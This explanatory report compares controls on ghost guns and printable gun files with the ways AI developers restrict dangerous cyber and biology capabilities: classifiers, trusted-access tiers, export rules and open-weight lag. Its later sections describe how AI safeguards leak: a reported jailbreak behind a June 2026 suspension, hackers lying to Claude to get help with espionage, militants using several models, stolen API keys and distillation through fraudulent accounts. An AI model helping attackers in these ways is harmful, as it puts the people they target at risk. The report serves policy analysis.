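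Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, arguing that Congress had given ATF power over firearms but not over parts that might become firearms. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits because it includes weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. He noted that in everyday speech, people may call an unfinished object by its finished name. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the court only had to find that some products fell within it. The court did not decide how unfinished a product must be to fall outside the rule.

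The decision interpreted a statute and didn't settle whether the Constitution protects making guns at home. A federal judge has struck down the rule for 3D-printed parts, citing the Fifth Amendment and a historical tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. The rule is therefore more legally secure for commercial kits than for printed guns.

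### The fight over printable gun files

The government can still regulate the sellers of kits, but anyone who has a *gun file*, a digital design for a 3D printer, can copy it for free. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The State Department then ordered the group to take the files down while it considered whether posting them broke arms-export rules. It reasoned that putting the designs online amounted to exporting them, because foreigners could download them. Wilson complied, but other sites already had copies and, as with released AI weights, nobody could recall them.

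Defense Distributed sued in 2015, claiming that the order violated its right to free speech. Its supporters pointed to court decisions from the 1990s that treated encryption source code as speech, and argued that a gun design conveys information just as a printed blueprint does. The government answered that it was regulating what the files could do, not any idea they expressed.

A federal appeals court declined to lift the restriction in 2016, without deciding the free-speech question. The majority reasoned that the group could still publish the files later if it won, but that files published now would stay online even if the government won. One judge dissented, calling the order an unlawful restraint on speech.

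In a settlement made public in July 2018, the State Department reversed its position and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files and to pay almost $40,000 towards the group's costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the change hours before the group's planned launch. He later ruled that the department had failed to justify its reversal or give Congress the required notice. Wilson responded by selling the files to customers inside the United States, which the export rules did not forbid.

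In 2020 the US government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. A court order delayed part of the move until 2021. By then, after six years of litigation, the government had some power over US websites under the export rules, but the original files were still easy to find.

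States have since passed their own laws against sharing the files. New Jersey made distribution a crime in 2018. California lets officials sue people who distribute gun files to anyone who lacks a manufacturer's licence or who help others make guns illegally. In February 2026, California and San Francisco sued the operators of two websites that, according to the complaint, directed visitors to more than 150 designs. 3D Printing Industry's *From Download to Deadly* reports that a state analyst downloaded files from a California internet address without any obstacle.

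Alexander Holladay, one of the defendants, and others have sued California in a Florida federal court. They argue that he publishes from Florida, beyond California's reach, and that his files are "digital sculptures" containing art and political satire. They add that a printer can't use the files until someone has processed them with other software. According to *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), an article from the gun-rights outlet AmmoLand, Holladay has stopped publishing new designs because he fears liability. If so, legal pressure can slow the supply of improved designs, though it does little about copies already in circulation. His decision to stop would also strengthen his argument that the law suppresses speech.

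### From files to printers and parts

Copies of the files were hard to remove, so lawmakers paid more attention to how people use them and what else people need to make a gun. By ATF's count, at least 17 states and the District of Columbia regulated home-made guns in some way by January 2025. Several states went further in 2026.

In 2023, Colorado banned the possession and sale of guns and frames without serial numbers. A law signed in May 2026 also bans using a 3D printer to make a gun or gun component. A first offence is a misdemeanour and later ones are felonies, according to EIN Presswire's *CO Dems’ Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns*, a release from the law's sponsors. Police can enforce such a law only when they learn of the printing, which usually happens in someone's home.

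New York's law, also signed in May, bans distributing gun files and bans possessing them with intent to make guns without a manufacturer's licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). The intent requirement spares people who merely look at a design, but prosecutors will have to prove what someone planned to do. The law will also require new printers sold in the state to block the printing of gun parts, once a task force has recommended standards.

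California followed on 26 September with a weaker printer law than its sponsors had proposed. The law depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for the blocking technology. The state's justice department must then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible, and then has up to two years to issue requirements. The sales restriction would begin a year later. If no standard appears by July 2029, the department can stop looking for one, so the restriction may never take effect (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026).

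Even a working standard would leave gaps. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the law exempts existing printers and that the software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. DNA screening produces similar false alarms. The printer check would also depend on a machine that the customer controls, as screening on benchtop synthesisers does. Critics, including the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, doubt that blocking can work.

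Another approach is to change the factory-made gun. Small printed devices can turn certain pistols, including many Glocks, into machine guns. Police submitted 658 suspected conversion devices of all kinds for tracing in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023. New York has therefore banned shops from selling readily convertible pistols, and Maryland, California and Connecticut have passed similar laws, according to WXXI News' *Gun groups sue over NY law* (2026). In 2025, Glock announced new models with internal changes. A manufacturer can redesign a pistol more easily than a government can remove the files for printing these devices from the internet, but New Yorkers may keep the older pistols they own. Gun-rights groups are suing over New York's law because it bans new sales of some of the country's most popular handguns.

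Local officials are also testing whether they can sue companies further up the supply chain. *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, October 2026) reported that the county was suing a maker of 3D-printing material over its marketing ties to 3D-printed guns.

Prosecutors can use ordinary possession laws against people whom all these measures miss. In 2021, investigators in Wisconsin searched the home of a convicted felon who they believed was printing guns and trading them for methamphetamine. They found several printers, conversion devices and a working plastic pistol that did not set off a metal detector. He had avoided every check on gun buyers, but his record made it a crime for him to have the pistol, and a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

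### Have these measures reduced home-made guns?

The national count of recovered home-made guns rose by 41% between 2021 and 2022 and by only 1% in 2023, the first full year of the federal kit rule. As of February 2026, ATF's *Firearms Trace Data Reports* page listed no national figures for 2024 or later. More recent evidence comes from states and cities, and most of it concerns places with their own restrictions.

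| Place | What police recovered | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Ghost guns | Peak in 2021 | More than 23% lower in 2023 |
| San Diego County | Ghost guns | 210 in 2023 | 129 in 2024 |
| Baltimore | Ghost guns | More than 500 in 2022 | 309 in 2024 |
| 20 US cities | 3D-printed guns | 32 in 2020 | 325 in 2024 |

The California figure comes from The Trace, which also reports that recoveries of other crime guns fell much less. A general decline in gun crime therefore can't explain the whole change. The county's figures come from the Times of San Diego (2025), and Baltimore's come from ABC News. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, found that recoveries of guns from Polymer80, a leading kit maker, fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024.

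This is fairly good evidence that pressure on kit sellers reduced the supply, but it can't show which measure had the most effect, because the federal rule, state bans and lawsuits against Polymer80 all came within a few years of one another. The decline also wasn't universal. Rhode Island's attorney general still described untraceable guns as a growing problem in his report on 2024, according to Ocean State Media's *Gun Crimes Decline in Rhode Island, But AG Flags Ghost Guns*.

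Some people may have switched from kits to printers. Michigan Public (2025), citing another Everytown study, reports that the number of printed guns counted in 20 cities grew tenfold in four years, to 325. Some of that growth may be because police became better at spotting them. The total is only slightly more than the number of ghost guns Baltimore alone recovered in 2024, so printing had replaced at most a small part of the kit trade by then.

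Fewer home-made guns do not necessarily mean fewer armed criminals, since a person who can't get a kit may still buy a stolen pistol from a friend. The kit rules more clearly succeed in returning sales to dealers, who check the buyer and record a serial number. The 2026 laws on files and printers are too new to judge. According to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, New York will at least require its police to report the printed guns they recover, which should give researchers a better count than they have had.

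## How is access to dangerous AI capabilities restricted today?

After Defense Distributed posted its gun files, nobody could get them back. Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly avoided that problem by keeping the models on their own servers. They can restrict a dangerous capability in five main ways: leave the relevant material out of training, keep the weights private, release the model to a small group first, block risky requests with *safeguard classifiers* (separate programs that check requests and answers), and lift some of those blocks for vetted users.

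AI companies voluntarily impose most of the restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities. The law has required few of them so far, although in June 2026 the US government's use of its export-control powers caused all users of one model to lose access temporarily.

### One virologist's request

Suppose a Canadian virologist at a US university is testing a vaccine against bird flu. To design a vaccine that keeps working as the virus evolves, she asks an AI model which changes to the virus's surface protein would let it escape the antibodies the vaccine produces. Somebody trying to make a virus that defeats vaccines could ask the same question in the same words.

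The developer can restrict the model's answers by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained language models this way. The models did badly on questions about dangerous biology and roughly as well as usual on other subjects, though they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the request. A model like this might give the virologist a vague or wrong answer, and checking her credentials wouldn't help, because the model wouldn't have learned the information. Filtering therefore suits models that anyone may download better than models whose developers want to offer the full capability to vetted scientists.

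Keeping the weights private makes the remaining layers possible, because the virologist's request then has to pass through the developer's computers. But the developer also has to be careful about publishing the code and training data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) point out that a skilled user with enough computing power can use them to train an equivalent model.

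A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a selected group of organisations that defend important software. The virologist would have had to use an older model that spring, whatever her credentials.

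By June the virologist could have used a public version, Claude Fable 5, but classifiers would probably have stopped her request. Fable 5 passes some high-risk questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. The next version, Fable 5.1, redirects biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and discloses the switch, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The virologist would get the weaker model's answer, if that model's own safeguards allowed one.

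A classifier can detect that a question is about making a virus harder to stop, but it can't identify who is asking. The last layer, the *trusted access programme*, is meant to address this. A developer vets users and then gives them capabilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programmes began with cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release and on 7 April 2026 announced Project Glasswing, which would let selected defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had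 anything similar.

The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the original group of roughly 50 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

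Anthropic chose these organisations largely for what they protect. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. A background check blocks a gun sale only if it finds a reason to refuse the buyer, and most adults pass. Under Glasswing, by contrast, nobody had access unless Anthropic saw a strong reason to give it. That makes sense for a small group, but it excludes competent defenders whose software few people use.

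Anthropic recognised this limit and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models, and that it knew of no other developer that did. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported this as a decision not to release Mythos-class models to the public.

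### One model as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public a week later. In the weeks before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards. None of the testers found a *universal jailbreak*, a single workaround that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

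Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, and vetted organisations get Mythos, which will help with more tasks in cybersecurity and biology. As of November 2026, the current versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that they scored 74.6% and 75.3% respectively on a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards interfered little with the kind of science that test covers. The virologist's work is much closer to what the safeguards are meant to stop.

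This arrangement lets Anthropic change which uses are open to the public without withholding the whole model. In September, for example, it began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop *exploits*, the code that takes advantage of them (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*).

Anthropic has also tried giving people the model's results without access to the model. Since August 2026, customers on its business plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They can't ask Mythos to write an attack because they can't send it requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Providing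 only results works well for a defined task such as repairing code, but a scientist exploring an open question usually needs to ask follow-up questions that nobody could build into a product in advance.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access for security professionals with three tiers. The table lists their terms as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. *Penetration testing* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a *red team* is a group that does this regularly.

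| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration, and the applicant's description of the work | Also proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation or a redacted report | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |
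| Security the organisation must confirm | Multi-factor login and access keys replaced every seven days | Also company-controlled devices, network limits and background checks | Also managed devices with malware protection |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a passport or similar photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. From 15 December, the tier also requires a login method that resists phishing. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models.

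The checks are much stricter for users who want to write exploits. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and provide evidence of recent work. An invented laboratory like Larry Wayne Harris's would fail these checks.

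Anthropic takes applicants' word for some of the requirements. For example, an organisation "attests" that it has done background checks on its staff, whereas the FBI itself checks people who want to handle select agents. But the FBI doesn't see what scientists do in the lab after they pass. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

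The rules are also meant to prevent diversion. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. As of December, Anthropic was not accepting applications for products that would let a firm's customers write their own requests to the model.

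Some organisations may not qualify even if they are who they claim to be. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

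The Cyber Verification Program would not help the virologist, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. She would need the separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August. The programme was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs, but by November life scientists could apply for access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives access to vetted organisations, so her university's standing would matter as well as her own.

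### OpenAI's programmes for security work

OpenAI began with a wider group than Anthropic when it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The programme used automated identity checks for individuals and offered less restricted models to a limited set of organisations. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to do more to prove they were defenders, and gave the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained further for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's small group of Mythos users and described OpenAI as trying to spread defensive tools widely while keeping them from attackers.

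The two companies' systems now look more alike. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, had two tiers as of late November 2026. Daybreak Blue is open to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. It reduces refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix worked. Daybreak Red is open only to approved organisations and covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

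Red approval also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and organisations can reach it only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also restricts its newest general models more tightly than some older ones. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval and enables it for that request.

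OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion resembles Glasswing's test of importance. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval, and users may not resell access or pass it to their customers. Even after approval, an administrator has to enable reduced refusals for particular users or projects. This limits how many people in a company can misuse the capability, and how much an outsider gains by stealing an ordinary employee's password.

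### OpenAI's programmes for biology

OpenAI offers vetted organisations two main routes to access for biological work. One gives them its general models. An organisation applying through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has to show its identity, the applicant's authority to act for it, and a research purpose that fits its mission. Vaccine development is an approved use, so the virologist's project would fit well if her university applied.

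The form also covers insider threats, the problem that the anthrax letters raised for select agents. It lists confidential ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. As with Anthropic's security requirements, the customer makes these declarations about itself, but giving false information breaches the contract and can end its access.

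The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, launched in April 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, they had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

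GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Research and Discovery, each with its own models and biological safeguards. OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan, but they can't connect their own software to the model under that plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lets teams working on defences such as disease surveillance and medical countermeasures connect their software free of charge. The virologist's laboratory might qualify for the academic plan or the biodefence programme.

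### Biological AI tools and the data behind them

The virologist might get a better answer from a *biological AI tool*, a model trained on data such as protein sequences, than from a general chatbot. University groups and small companies make many of these tools, and scientists normally share code and data so that others can check and build on their work. A small laboratory may also lack the money or staff to run a model on its own servers for everyone who wants to use it.

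In January 2026, NTI published Carter and Butchello's framework for how these developers could limit access. The framework is based on case studies of existing controls, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. It sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. Users of tools at the other three levels would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

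The framework also lets a developer apply the user checks of a lower risk level if it offers a tool only through its own server, because it then keeps control of the tool. For example, a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, could help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. The virologist might be able to query it after a fairly simple check but have to pass a stricter one to download it.

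Some companies already divide access in similar ways. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 through its servers, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through a server and lets researchers download a smaller version, which it trained without many viral sequences. Commercial interests also influence these choices, so we can't tell from these examples how many developers would restrict a tool for security reasons alone.

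Security was more clearly the reason for restricting some data and tools from the *Science* study that found AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening software. Microsoft worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to put the data and tools behind tiered access because they could help someone design sequences that evade screening.

The NTI framework is voluntary, and Carter and Butchello expect developers to adapt the details. They recommend that research funders provide low-cost or free computing to developers who manage access properly. This support could matter more than the exact risk levels, because a laboratory that can't afford a server must either publish its model or keep it to itself. They also want criteria that legitimate scientists can meet in varied circumstances, which is a reason not to rely on something as simple as a university email address.

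In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that scientists restrict some of the data used to train these tools, using a scale of Biosecurity Data Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would remain open. The restrictions would cover a small amount of new data that could give a model dangerous capabilities, particularly data linking changes in a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.

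Some biological databases already restrict access. Researchers must meet strict conditions to use many collections of human genomes, mainly to protect privacy. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. The proposal in *Science* is more promising for future experiments than for past ones, because the published genomes of known viruses are already on computers around the world. It would also require scientists to judge which results are dangerous before publishing them, which is difficult when nobody knows what a future model could learn from the data.

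### What the law requires

US federal law has no equivalent of select agent registration for AI models. No statute requires Anthropic or OpenAI to check a virologist's credentials before answering her question, and their trusted access programmes are governed by contracts that the companies write and can change. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The Act gives these frameworks some legal force, but each company still decides most of what its framework contains.

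In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced AI models to much of the world. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted those whose weights were already public. Most requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with other countries.

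Even if the rule had survived, it would not have affected the virologist's request. It covered the export of model weights, much as the Australia Group's members control the export of fermenters, and a person who uses a model on a company's servers receives only answers.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, and since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, and in serious cases it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

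The Act doesn't specify who may use a model, so developers can choose how to reduce the risk. Its accompanying code of practice gives examples that match most of the layers above, including filtering training data, checking requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users. A company can show that it complies by following the code or by other means. Vetting biologists is therefore a legally recognised way to meet the Act's duty to control risk, but the Act doesn't require it.

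The 2002 Act behind the United States' select agent rules gives the government power over biological agents and toxins, but not over AI model weights. The regulations cover some genetic material, such as DNA that can produce an infectious virus by itself, but not a computer file that describes that DNA. The government might be able to set conditions on how registered laboratories use AI when they work with select agents. It would probably need a new law from Congress to require a licence for a model used by everyone else.

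### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after announcing Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also reported the directive and the shutdown.

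The government's reason is less certain. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

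Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as minor, and the government may have known something it didn't share. But if Anthropic's account is right, the order did not fit the concern well, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. The directive would have cut off the Canadian virologist even if her university had already vetted her, but it would not have barred an American with bad intentions. Export law lets the government act quickly against foreign access, which may explain why the order took this form.

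Anthropic also objected to the standard that the directive implied. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Instead, it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or difficult to find, and kept customer data for 30 days so that it could detect and stop those that succeeded. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies could hardly release new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

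The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with official approval, and Turner reported in the technology site Digit that the company was preparing to bring Fable 5 back worldwide. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality, which none of the layers the virologist met was designed to do.

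## Where do AI restrictions leak, and how much time do they buy?

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, apparently because officials had heard of a jailbreak. But someone who can steal a vetted customer's password or download a similar model doesn't need a jailbreak. AI restrictions can fail in the same five ways as controls on pathogens and guns, and most of these failures have already happened in some form. Other developers also keep catching up with the most capable models, so even a restriction that doesn't leak may only delay the spread of a capability. Its value then depends partly on how defenders use that time.

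### Insiders and stolen access

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google has a large security staff, but he removed files for months before anyone stopped him. He didn't take a model's weights.

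A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, as with bacteria, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. The 2023 leak of Meta's Llama is still one of the best-known cases of weights getting out.

Accounts are easier to steal than weights. In early 2025 Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group it accused of using customers' stolen access keys to break into its AI service and resell access. According to Microsoft, people used that access to make harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Stricter vetting of customers would not have helped, because the stolen keys belonged to genuine customers. Anthropic and OpenAI now require short-lived keys and approved network addresses for some security work, which should make a stolen key less useful.

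### Requests that pass the safeguards

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They got Claude's help by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

University of Cambridge researchers reported another case in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and weapons engineering, including designing explosive devices. AI developers' policies forbid terrorist use, but because the militants used several companies' models, no single company could have cut them off by closing their accounts. Their use of the models doesn't show whether the models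 made their attacks any worse.

### Switching models and copying them

If one model refuses a request, the user can also look for another with weaker safeguards. In August 2026 the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The attackers may have chosen these agents for their price or privacy, without first trying a better-guarded model. But if the agents ran on downloaded models, no developer could have stopped them.

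Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and some developers build in very few. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

Developers can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

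Distillation may copy dangerous abilities less well than ordinary ones. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. One possible reason is that a copier can learn only from the answers it gets, and safeguards withhold many of the dangerous ones. If so, safeguards on a served model would also slow down copying. But Kimi K3 might be weaker for other reasons, such as having less computing power, so this is only a plausible guess.

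### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the estimated delay depends on which models are compared. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model, was about 148 to 159, wider than the eight-point gap.

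General ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to ones that call for more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

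AISI also ran longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Across both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

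AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

More importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models released before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be true, because a model only a few months behind can still be much weaker if the leaders have just made a large advance.

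Later figures suggest a slightly longer lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in its summary for 16 October, puts the lag at six to seven months and ranks Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
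| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't form a trend, because they come from different tests. They may also share some errors. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap if the people running them use outside hosting companies that degrade the open models' performance.

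The lag also varies between skills. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. If the company's own figures are right, by August 2026 open models had almost no lag in finding flaws but were still well behind in exploiting them.

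Z.ai planned to delay the public release of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for security checks and to limit its most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users at first, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A developer of open models can therefore restrict access for a while before it publishes the weights.

The cyber estimates do not apply to biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, but that testing biological ability typically requires slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

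### What monitoring catches

Some misuse gets past the safeguards but is caught afterwards by people who review suspicious activity. CBS News reported on 10 September 2026, in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

The case is encouraging because real scientists might well pass an identity check, so a developer that checked only credentials could have missed them. But the wording doesn't establish that they wanted to make a weapon, and outsiders can't easily judge whether they did. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. As with people refused access to select agents, we know about some of those the check caught but not how many it missed.

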